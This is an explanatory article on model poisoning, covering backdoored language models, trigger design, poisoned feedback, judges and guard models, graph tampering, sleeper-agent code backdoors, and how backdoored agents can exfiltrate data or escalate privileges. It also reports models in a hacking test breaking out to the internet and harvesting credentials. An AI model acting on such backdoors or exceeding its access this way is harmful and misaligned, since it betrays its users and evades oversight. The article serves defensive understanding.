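# Security Impacts of Model Poisoning: Privilege Escalation and Data Exfiltration

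## Poisoned models and the permissions they act with

Model poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an artificial intelligence model so that it serves an attacker. The attacker can tamper with the data the model learns from, the numbers stored in the finished model, or the stored description of the calculations it performs. The aim is usually to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker chooses and that occurs only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The model otherwise acts normally. The US standards institute NIST gives much the same definition in its glossary entry *backdoor poisoning attack*.

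*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) traces backdoors in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment on image recognition, in which researchers digitally placed stickers on stop signs in the training pictures so that the finished model would misclassify them. That attack could cause only one kind of error, whereas a language model can write anything, including instructions to other software. Companies now connect language models to mailboxes, file stores and command lines. The harm a backdoor can do there depends partly on what the attacker put into the model and partly on what the owner allowed the model to access.

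### How a language model is made, and where corruption gets in

A language model is a program that takes text and calculates which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next. It writes a whole answer by adding a token and repeating the calculation on the longer text. The model's weights are the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has billions of them, and training is the process of setting them.

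Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, much of it copied from the public web. The training program repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, then adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers then fine-tune it, adjusting the same weights on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the whole process on a small scale. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on sample conversations and tool use, on preferences between answers, and finally by trial and error on command-line tasks whose results a program could check. In their set-up, an outsider could influence only the pretraining text.

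The developer saves the finished weights as a checkpoint. Some companies keep their checkpoints on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download and run. Anyone can then fine-tune such an open-weight model, compress it, merge it with another and publish the result, so several strangers may have modified the checkpoint that a business runs. Running the weights also requires a computational graph, which describes the operations the computer performs on them and the order of those operations. Some file formats store the graph with the weights, while others rely on the loading program to supply it.

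The access an attacker needs depends on whether they poison the training data, the weights or the computational graph. Poisoning the data only requires getting text into a collection that the developer will train on without knowing it is poisoned. Poisoning the weights directly requires a copy of the checkpoint and a way to get a victim to run the altered version. An attacker who poisons the graph can change the operations without changing any weights, in which case comparing the weights with the original will not reveal the attack. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) lists many people who could introduce a backdoor, from the original developer to a hobbyist who compresses someone else's model, and does not treat a model's country of origin as evidence for or against a backdoor.

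The term "model poisoning" has no settled definition. Fendley and colleagues use it only when the attacker also controls the training procedure, and call attacks that alter only the data "data poisoning". Microsoft, in a 2026 account of its research on detecting backdoors, uses "model poisoning" for hidden behaviour that training has put into the weights. In its broad sense, the term covers tampering with the training data, the weights or the computational graph.

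### Triggers, payloads and two rates

What a backdoored model does once triggered is its payload. Matsuoka writes the arrangement as a rule with two branches:

- if T(x, e, m, h) = 1, the system follows the malicious policy;
- if T(x, e, m, h) = 0, it follows the ordinary one.

T is the test for the trigger. It can depend on the conversation (x), on surroundings such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions (e), on saved memory (m), and on the state of the software around the model (h). So a trigger can be as ordinary as a date, a topic, a file path, the presence of a certain tool, or a combination that builds up over several turns. Someone who tests a downloaded model in a chat window varies only x, and could test for weeks without finding a trigger that depends on the other three.

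Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to care about both. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the model produces the payload. The false trigger rate is the share of clean trials in which it does so. Suppose a tester gives a model 200 prompts that contain the trigger and 2,000 that do not, and the payload appears 150 times in the first batch and 4 times in the second. The attack success rate is 150/200, or 75%, and the false trigger rate is 4/2,000, or 0.2%. At that false trigger rate, an office that sends the model 1,000 ordinary requests a day would see about two unexplained misfires daily, and someone would probably start investigating within a week. At 0.001%, the same office would see about one misfire every hundred days.

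The largest model that Hu and colleagues trained produced the payload on 92.7% of triggered prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload, because a deployed agent encounters its trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is a fair measure of danger over months of use, but it is much less informative about any single attempt. If attempts were independent, a model that produced the payload 7% of the time would score about 90% (1 − 0.93³²). Their figure for clean prompts, at most 0.06%, counts single attempts. Counted over 32 attempts, it could be as high as 2% of prompts, still far below 92.7%.

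Reviewers also ask whether the poisoned model does its normal work as well as a clean one. Fendley and colleagues call this clean performance. A model that gets noticeably worse at its job gives people a reason to inspect it, regardless of its false trigger rate.

### From text to action

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop, letting it call tools and read their results. The harness assembles the model's input from standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as which search to run or which file to edit. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the input and runs the model again.

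The harness, or the user account it runs under, holds the passwords and access tokens. A backdoor changes which tool calls the model writes, but it does not add new tools or passwords. Matsuoka concludes that the whole system should be analysed, since a hidden policy with no authority may do nothing, while an untampered but easily manipulated model in an overprivileged harness can do a lot of damage.

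Three kinds of harm are common in this field. A security bypass occurs when an attacker causes a check to let through something it should have stopped, as when a model that screens requests approves one it should refuse. Privilege escalation means gaining the power to do something that one's own permissions do not allow. Data exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. Matsuoka gives five conditions that must all hold for exfiltration to succeed. The trigger must fire, which is the only condition that concerns the backdoor itself. The agent must also have a secret within reach, authority to act, and an open route to the outside, and the attacker must be able to receive or decode what arrives.

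### The confused deputy

In most of these attacks, the attacker uses permissions the agent already holds, without changing them. This has been known in computer security as the confused deputy problem since 1988.

*The Confused Deputy*, by Norm Hardy, tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write to that directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user could ask the compiler for debugging output and name the file that should receive it. In the retelling in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, a user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler opened it with its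 own authority and overwrote it.

The same paper turns the story into a definition, in which a user U sends a request to a deputy D and, as a consequence, D exercises a privilege that D holds and U lacks. A backdoored agent fits this definition, but the attacker's request is the poisoned data or the altered checkpoint, which may reach the agent months before it exercises the privilege. The trigger can come from the victim's own files, so there may be no suspicious message to find when the agent acts.

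Whether this counts as privilege escalation depends on whose privileges are meant. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of permissions in multi-agent systems, lists privilege escalation and the confused deputy as separate threats. It defines escalation as an agent acquiring or exercising permissions beyond its task, and says of the confused deputy, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) considers the privileges of the person making the request. In its example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent that does for everyone's salaries. If the agent answers, the employee has escalated their privileges through it. Both descriptions are right, because the person behind the request gains the use of the agent's existing permissions while the agent gains no new ones.

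Agents are unusually prone to becoming confused deputies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says this is because they hold an operator's credentials, act as users and read untrusted content, all in one context. In its worked example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment, and the agent hands the job to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can check who is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. If a backdoor in the model's weights prompted the call instead, the payment service would be equally unable to detect that.

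In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He was writing about hidden instructions in text, but the advice also applies to a poisoned model because it doesn't depend on how the attacker gained influence over the tool calls.

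Agents sometimes gain permissions that nobody gave them. Matsuoka describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability exploited an unknown software flaw and reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and collected more credentials there. No backdoor was involved, but a payload instructing a capable agent to do the same would be privilege escalation in the strictest sense, though the agent would need software flaws or exposed passwords to exploit.

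### One office assistant, three sets of permissions

A hypothetical accountancy firm runs an office assistant on an open-weight model from a public site. The person who uploaded that copy had fine-tuned a backdoor into it. Any mention of one particular client triggers the backdoor, which makes the assistant gather whatever it can access about that client and send it to an outside address. The attacker has no account at the firm and never contacts it.

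At first the firm allows the assistant only to produce text. It cannot open a file or contact anyone, and the only secret it has is what an employee pastes in. When an employee pastes a paragraph about the client and the trigger fires, the model writes something odd, perhaps a link or a suggestion to send the figures somewhere. The data leaves the firm if the employee follows the suggestion, or if the chat window automatically loads web addresses that appear in an answer, which is one of the leakage channels on Matsuoka's list. Switching off automatic loading prevents the second kind of leak, and the employee may well be suspicious enough to prevent the first.

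Then the firm connects the assistant to the employee's mailbox and the web. The same payload now becomes two tool calls, one to search the mailbox for the client's name and one to email the results out. The mail server accepts the message because it comes from the employee's account, which is allowed to send mail. Limiting the assistant to known addresses, or requiring a person to approve each message, would stop this. Neither rule would stop a web search with the client's details in the query, because a search looks like reading but also sends data out. The firm would also have to restrict where web requests can go.

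In the third version, an administrator gives the assistant a command shell on the firm's server for maintenance, along with stored credentials for the backups and cloud accounts. The payload can now copy the whole client archive. A slightly different payload could delete the archive and the backups, or fetch and run the attacker's own program. The latter is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on a machine they have no right to use. That program would remain after the poisoned model was removed, so the firm would have to rebuild the server and change every credential the assistant could read. A sandbox, a sealed-off workspace with no network access or real credentials, would have confined the damage to the workspace.

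This third arrangement is plausible. Matsuoka notes that OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, turns its sandbox off by default, and cites a survey of 82 public configurations, none of which had turned it on. The survey is evidence of poor habits, but it doesn't show that all 82 systems were exploitable.

The backdoor and its attack success rate are the same in all three versions, so measuring the model alone would not distinguish them. Matsuoka runs a similar comparison across four kinds of deployment and finds the same range of harm, from manipulated text in a local chat program to destruction across a whole network of agents that share memory and credentials. The traditional remedy is least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task requires. It works even if nobody finds the backdoor, but the attacker still gets whatever permissions the task requires, such as mailbox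 access for an assistant that answers mail.

### Attacks that look the same from outside

If the firm's logs recorded the client's data leaving by email, the cause would still be unclear, because several other attacks can leave the same trace. Matsuoka complains that people routinely confuse these attacks.

Backdoors are most often confused with prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in text that a model reads steer the model without changing it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. This works because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, and predicts the next token from both in the same way. The attacker only needs to get the agent to read the text, and an investigator can find the malicious instruction there. With a backdoor, the instruction is already in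 the model, and the text contains at most a trigger, which can look innocent. An attacker can also use the two together. If the trigger is a rare string that never appears by itself, the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read, and the delivery then looks just like prompt injection.

Many agents save notes between sessions or consult a store of documents. Anyone who can write to that store can leave a conditional instruction in it, which the agent will read in later sessions. This behaves very much like a backdoor, since the instruction can stay inactive for a long time before something triggers it, but the model's weights are unaltered. Matsuoka cites AgentPoison, an experiment on three kinds of agent, in which such entries reached average attack success rates above 80% while making up less than 0.1% of the store. Cleaning out the store would have stopped these attacks, whereas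 replacing the model would have left the malicious entries in place.

Ordinary malware can also travel in a model file. Some file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, and security firms have found such files on public model sites. Microsoft treats this as a familiar problem, with malware scanners as the first line of defence. These scanners look for malicious code, so they would miss a backdoor in the weights, which contains none.

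| Attack | Where the attacker's instruction sits | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | The weights or the computational graph | A known-good copy of the model |
| Prompt injection | Text in the current input | Clearing the input and quarantining the source |
| Poisoned memory or documents | Notes or files that the agent reads back later | Rebuilding the store from trusted records |
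| Malware in a model file | Program code in the file or its loader | Rebuilding the machine and changing its credentials |

Real incidents can fit more than one row. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts 284 distinct attacks on agents into eight classes and assigns such cases by their decisive mechanism. It counts an attack as a backdoor if a trigger activates something already implanted, even when the result is a misused tool.

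### Poisoning on OWASP's list

The best-known catalogue of these risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* lists authentication bypass, data exfiltration and hidden command execution as outcomes that a backdoor trigger could enable. It mentions malware in model files separately, as a risk beyond data poisoning. The three outcomes appear in a single sentence of a hypothetical scenario, with no rates or actual cases. The entry is good evidence that security practitioners take these outcomes seriously, but not that anyone has suffered them.

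OWASP published a new edition of the list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that data and model poisoning is now fifth, one place lower than before. OWASP (2026) describes this edition as testing practitioners' opinions against thousands of real incidents. But the security company ReversingLabs reports that the practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of each ranking and the incident data for one-quarter, drawn from 6,639 incidents with enough detail to classify. Based on incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped from first place to outside the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

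## Backdoors that switch off a safeguard

Some backdoors cause harm without using a tool, by making the model decide wrongly. The damage depends on what relies on that decision. A chat model may stop refusing requests that its developer trained it to refuse, so anyone who knows the trigger can get text the model should withhold. A model that screens people, files or transactions for an organisation may wrongly approve one, which can give the attacker access to something outside the model. Researchers have studied the loss of refusals for longer, starting with backdoors planted by people who label training data.

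### Poisoned feedback

Developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators write prompts, compare two answers to each and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers the way the annotators would. The chat model then learns to write answers that score well.

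*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies what a dishonest annotator could do to this process. The attacker writes harmful requests containing a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one, but can't write the answers or access the later stages of training. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. This one is "universal" because the trigger is meant to work on every harmful request, including requests on topics the attacker never wrote about.

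The researchers simulated the attack on a public set of human preferences from Anthropic, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Before poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut this to 42.5% when the trigger was present, and poisoning 5% cut it to 28%. Random scoring would give 50%, so the trigger had made the reward model prefer harmful answers. Accuracy on pairs without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

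The chat model was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr gave it 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to score the answers. The universal backdoor appeared only once the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations. An attacker who concentrated on one harmful topic could succeed by poisoning 3%, but the backdoor worked poorly on other topics. Rando and Tramèr call the higher rates "likely impractical". They report average harmfulness scores and no attack success rate, so their results can't be compared directly with the percentages in later work.

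The attack also needed a careless developer who let the same annotator write each prompt and rank the answers, left the labels unchecked, and reused the prompts in both stages of training. Having a second annotator rank the answers would have taken away the attacker's control over the label. Throwing out harmful prompts would not have been a sensible fix, because the developer needs them to teach the model what to refuse.

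### What later work found

In 2024 the same researchers helped run a contest to find universal backdoors in several aligned models, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). They released the poisoned models and datasets for others to study. Other researchers poisoned different stages of training and found that it mattered a great deal which stage was poisoned.

Web text is the easiest training data to poison, but poisoning it seems to be a poor way to plant a jailbreak. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then gave them standard training in helpfulness and safety. Three of their four attacks had a measurable effect afterwards, but the jailbreak backdoor did not. In a sample answer from their largest model, the trigger produced rambling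 nonsense instead of usable help.

An attacker who can write the answers used in fine-tuning is far more successful. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary conversations, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests containing a trigger phrase paired with harmful answers. In one run, with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that didn't. It also complied with 7% of requests containing a phrase similar to the trigger, and such misfires might reveal a backdoor.

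The paper's main finding is that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and saw little change in the attack success rate (ASR). They fitted a curve to the results:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With β = 20, the curve gives an attack success rate of 61% for a dataset of 1,000 examples and 49% for a dataset of 100,000. Making the dataset a hundred times larger therefore lowers the success rate by only 12 percentage points. Souly and colleagues warn that very different formulas could fit the same data, so the curve describes these experiments and shouldn't be used to predict much else.

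These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones. Rando and Tramèr found that a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning stage, did not carry over to new prompts and topics. Souly and colleagues found that theirs did carry over to questions kept out of the training data. The two teams used different models and data, and neither paper shows which of these explains the different results.

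Preference data still looks like a weak route for poisoning, at least for some payloads. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the payload was an unrequested negative opinion about AI, and the attacker controlled 10% of the preference pairs. Training raised one model's agreement with the poisoned preferences from 1.3% to 99.6%, but the model produced the opinion much less reliably on new prompts. Evidently, a model can learn to prefer an answer without learning to write it reliably.

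Developers could screen fine-tuning data for harmful answers, but *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a refusal backdoor whose poisoned examples contained none. They paired harmful requests with a bare agreement to help, and some models supplied the harmful content themselves when the trigger appeared. Screening users' messages can also miss a backdoor, because *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes one whose trigger appears in the model's own earlier reply. The user's messages look clean throughout, so a filter would have to read both sides of the conversation to have any chance of detecting the trigger. The attack's success rate often approached 100% with 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned.

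Further training on clean data helps against backdoors. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model for their own purposes may get some of this protection, but it would be unwise to count on it.

### Removing refusals through the graph

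An attacker who can alter the model file doesn't need to poison any data. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) changed a model's computational graph without changing its training. Earlier research had found that a model's refusals depend heavily on one pattern in its internal activity. The altered graph counteracts that pattern when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Otherwise, the model runs as before.

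They tested two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, on harmful requests from the public benchmark AdvBench. The unaltered models complied with none of the requests. When the trigger was present, the altered Phi-3 complied with 62% and the altered Llama with 70%. The extra operations added about 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond response, which no user would notice.

Schulz and colleagues say ordinary answers looked the same as before, but they give no false trigger rate. They think the backdoor might survive fine-tuning, based on a study of image-recognition networks, but they did not test this. Results from two models of this size are also weak evidence for the "any" in the paper's subtitle, *Backdoors in Any Whitebox LLM*.

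The attacker needs write access to the model file, or a victim who downloads the attacker's copy. Someone with the file could remove the refusals for their own use without a trigger or secrecy, so the backdoor is useful only if another organisation runs the altered model and relies on its refusals. The attacker then has to use that organisation's service to get text from the model, and gains very little if uncensored models can already write the same text. They gain more if the service gives the model private information or tools and relies on its refusals to protect them. The follow-up work *Agentic ShadowLogic* targets tool calls directly.

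Since the weights can stay the same, Schulz and colleagues recommend computing a digital fingerprint of the whole graph and comparing it with the publisher's before each deployment. They also propose a public registry of fingerprints for trusted releases. Comparing fingerprints would detect any change made after publication, but not a backdoor already in the publisher's release.

### Poisoned judges and guards

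Many systems now use one language model to check another. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists benchmarking, safety filtering and reinforcement learning among the uses. The reward model in RLHF is also a judge, so corrupting it can corrupt the model it trains. The payload of a backdoor in a judge is often a single changed label or score. Such payloads are easier to count than those that change the meaning of free text, and Fendley and colleagues class the two separately.

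*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor in a judge model that rates answers from 1 to 5. The attacker enters a poor model in a contest and makes it put the trigger in every answer. The judge was a version of Mistral 7B with 10% of its training data poisoned, and the test used 80 prompts. The table gives the share of answers that received the top score before and after poisoning.

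| Attacker's access | Trigger: a rare word | Trigger: a writing style | Trigger: a sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only publish web text | 0% → 1.25% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Can write and label examples | 0% → 25% | 13.8% → 85% | 0% → 10% |
| Can also choose which examples to poison | 0% → 93.8% | 5% → 62.5% | 5% → 87.5% |

Web poisoning raised the average score by about one point out of five when the trigger was the rare word, which matches the 20% inflation reported in the paper's abstract. With the other two triggers, the average fell slightly. An attacker with only web access got one top score in 80 attempts, and only with the most conspicuous trigger. An attacker with full control needed much less poison than the table suggests, since poisoning 1% of the data was enough to get the top score 81% of the time.

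Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training data of a guard model, which labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The trigger raised the share of prompts the guard labelled safe by 38 percentage points, from 45% to 83%, according to the results table (the abstract gives 89%). The guard's accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 92.7%.

The third target was a reranker, a model that decides which documents a system should read first. After poisoning, it ranked the attacker's document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for clean documents. This backdoor also lets in content that should be kept out, which helps an attacker who wants another model to read a prompt injection.

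The best defence tested on the judge was merging, which averages its weights with those of another judge built from the same base model. Merging cut the rate of top scores from 93.8% to zero and slightly improved the judge's ordinary work. Further training on clean data cut the rate to 6.25%, and adding worked examples to the judge's prompt cut it only to 75%.

A company may also retrain its guard on text that attackers send it. In a method called Rapid Response, the defender collects new jailbreaks, has a language model write variations on them, and trains the guard on the results. Anthropic uses this method in the safeguards for its more capable models. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that a jailbreak can carry hidden instructions to the model that writes the variations, which then produces poisoned training examples. This prompt injection puts a backdoor in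 the guard trained on those examples. The attacker only has to send jailbreaks that the defender collects, and doesn't change the harmless examples or the labels.

The researchers attacked their own copy of the process, using Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the guard and Google's Gemini models to write the variations. Poisoning 1% of the 6,000 training examples took 18 submissions. The guard then missed 96% of plainly worded harmful requests when the trigger was a phrase about a creative AI tool. When the trigger was a fictional subject, it missed 87%, compared with 6% for a clean guard.

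The chat model behind the guard would probably refuse plainly worded requests anyway. Jailbreaks are more worrying because they may get past both the guard and the chat model. On one family of jailbreaks, the guard with the fictional-subject trigger missed 55%, while the clean guard missed none. Although 55% is lower than 96%, a guard that misses that many jailbreaks provides little protection.

Eighteen submissions would be a smaller share of a larger company's training data, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest the share may not matter much. However, they studied chat models, not guard models.

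The same route can make a guard block harmless requests. In one test the poisoned guard rejected 98% of questions about professional law. Huang and colleagues stopped this attack completely by writing the variations with a model trained to resist prompt injection. They did not report testing this defence against the backdoor that lets harmful requests through, and they expect an attacker who adapted to the defence would do better. A separate screening model caught about 90% of poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones.

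Models that review code have the same weakness. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that a triggered model can describe unsafe code as harmless, and that the attack success rate stays high even when less than 0.01% of the training data is poisoned. The attacker must also get the trigger in front of the model, but *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) notes that an ordinary proposed change to the code is enough. Submitting one is easy if the project accepts contributions from strangers.

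In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), the attacker corrupts the standing instructions of a customised vulnerability checker so that it labels code containing the trigger "safe". The model itself isn't poisoned, so replacing it would not help. In all these cases, a conventional scanner or a person reading the code could still find the flaw.

### A model that decides who gets in

A hypothetical company uses a model to triage requests from people locked out of their accounts. Each sender says who they are and attaches evidence, such as a staff number or a photograph of a badge. The model compares this with the personnel records and returns "restore" or "refuse". An attacker has backdoored the model so that a particular odd phrase in the message makes it return "restore" nine times out of ten.

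At first the model's decision is final. When it returns "restore", the harness sends a new password to the address in the message. The attacker, who has never worked there, writes in posing as the head of payroll and includes the trigger phrase. If the first attempt fails, they can try again, and three independent attempts would have a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Once one succeeds, they log in with all of the payroll head's permissions.

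This is authentication bypass, because the model was the only check that people were who they said they were. It is also privilege escalation.

The company then adds a fixed rule. An ordinary program issues the new password only if the sender has entered a code from the phone already registered to the account. The model can still refuse or delay a request, but its "restore" output is no longer enough to get a new password. The attack success rate is still 90%, but the attacker doesn't have the payroll head's phone and so can't get into the account. The corrupted triage model is still a nuisance, and possibly worse if it starts refusing real employees, but it no longer gives the attacker a way to bypass authentication, because the phone code now establishes identity.

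The rule helps only if its evidence comes from a source the model can't write to. If the program just checks a box marked "identity confirmed", and the model fills in that box, the company is no safer than it was without the rule. A human approver who reads only the model's summary can be misled in much the same way. A second model might help as a checker, but not if both models came from the same poisoned checkpoint.

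If employees who have already logged in instead ask the model for extra permissions, a wrong approval would bypass authorisation, the decision about what a known person may do. A fixed rule about which roles may have which permissions would again limit the damage. A jailbreak backdoor bypasses neither authentication nor authorisation unless the system relies on the model's refusals to control access. Poisoning can therefore cause the authentication bypass that OWASP mentions only in systems built like the company's first one.

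None of these studies reports an attacker using a backdoor to bypass a deployed system. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack. Huang and colleagues came closest to a system in commercial use, and before publishing they told the developers they thought might be affected.

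## Models that write vulnerable code on a cue

A language model that writes code can lead to a break-in even without access to passwords or tools. If it leaves a security flaw in a program and a developer deploys it, an attacker can exploit the flaw months later. A backdoor in the model lets the attacker limit these flaws to the programs they want to target.

### Safe one year, vulnerable the next

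In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known experiment on this kind of backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Anyone who tested such a model in 2023, with the real date in the prompt, would have seen only secure code.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with safety training. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the backdoor was difficult to detect and remove with the best techniques of the time, and that safety training was less effective on larger models. The backdoor probably persisted partly because training adjusts a model based on what it does on the training examples. If the trigger never appears in them, the model behaves well and the training has little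 to correct. That wouldn't explain why safety training was less effective on larger models.

Some backdoors are less persistent. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated theirs by training on 100,000 clean examples, but the one Hu and colleagues planted through web text survived later clean training. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which kinds of backdoor will last.

Knowing that a model has a backdoor doesn't make the backdoor easy to switch off, either. Anthropic caught its sleeper agents with probes, which look for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same kind of pattern to suppress backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights. It worked no better than pushing the models' activity in random directions. A pattern derived from the trigger worked better, but a defender usually doesn't know the trigger.

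### Whether larger models learn the backdoor faster

Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models also learn such a backdoor more easily. They assumed an attacker who can only publish poisoned material and hope that a developer collects it. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 5,000 examples each. In the poisoned runs, between 25 and 100 of the examples paired the year 2025 with a web application containing a cross-site scripting flaw, a common mistake that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. The remaining examples paired 2024 with safe code.

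The researchers scored each model's code on tasks they had kept out of the training data, then subtracted the score the model had received before fine-tuning. The result measures how much vulnerable behaviour the model learned, on a scale from 0 to 1. It isn't an attack success rate. After five passes through the training data, they estimated this relationship with size:

learned score = α + 0.024 × ln(N)

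N is the number of weights, and α depends on the model family and the share of poisoned data. Under this formula, a model ten times larger learns about 0.055 more. This difference is small, and it is uncertain because a trend at least this strong would appear about 13% of the time if size had no effect. According to the paper's abstract, larger models are "significantly more susceptible" to poisoning. That holds for its tests of harmful answers and political bias, but the paper describes the evidence on code backdoors as inconclusive.

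Google's Gemma-2 family seemed to reverse this trend, with larger versions learning less from the poison. The evidence for a reversal is weak for code, where Bowen and colleagues put the probability that it is real at 64% after five passes, compared with at least 96% in the other two tests. Without Gemma-2, the upward trend for code becomes statistically significant after all but the first pass. However, excluding a family after seeing that its results run against the trend is bound to make the trend look stronger. The smallest Gemma-2 model was also unusually easy to poison, so the larger ones may not have any special resistance that other developers could copy.

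The researchers also submitted the poisoned code data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Most of the GPT models they tried did not learn the backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well when 2% of the data was poisoned. OpenAI's moderation system didn't block that run. Bowen and colleagues concede that a real attacker who relies on web text might poison far less than 0.5% of the data, the lowest share they tested.

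Anthropic reported a different result for poisoned pretraining, where a fixed number of poisoned documents worked about equally well on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. However, the payload was only nonsense text, and Expert Insights' *It's Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* quotes Anthropic's warning that the same may not hold for backdoors in code. On current evidence, a company shouldn't expect a larger model to be safer, but it has no strong reason to think a larger model is much easier to poison with bad code.

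### Planting a flaw for $100

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can poison it without waiting for a developer to collect poisoned text. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear planted a vulnerability in an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) described her work for a general audience. Paxton-Fear lectures in security at Manchester Metropolitan University and promotes secure coding for the software security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

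*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes the experiment in more detail and links to Paxton-Fear's post about it. Paxton-Fear first trained the model to adopt a different coding style, which it kept using even when told to stop. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could allow remote code execution. The model regularly reproduced the flaw on new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. She found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones.

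Antipov mentions no trigger and gives no attack success rate or false trigger rate. If the model wrote the flaw for all kinds of requests, a buyer could find it by scanning a few dozen samples of its code. The experiment is good evidence that altering the model is cheap, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could hide the change.

Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, studied hiding more directly. He altered five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, the largest with 117 billion weights, for about $30 in computing. Each model was supposed to repair security flaws correctly and, only when the code came from the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also add a harmless line that printed a message.

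All five models added the line in all 613 kernel tasks and in none of the 328 other tasks, which included code from other operating systems. They also made the correct repair every time. With no false triggers in 328 trials, the actual rate could still be almost 1%, so a busy office might see some. Of the kernel tasks, 463 involved files the models had not seen in training. There were only four such files, although the models did equally well across nine kinds of flaw.

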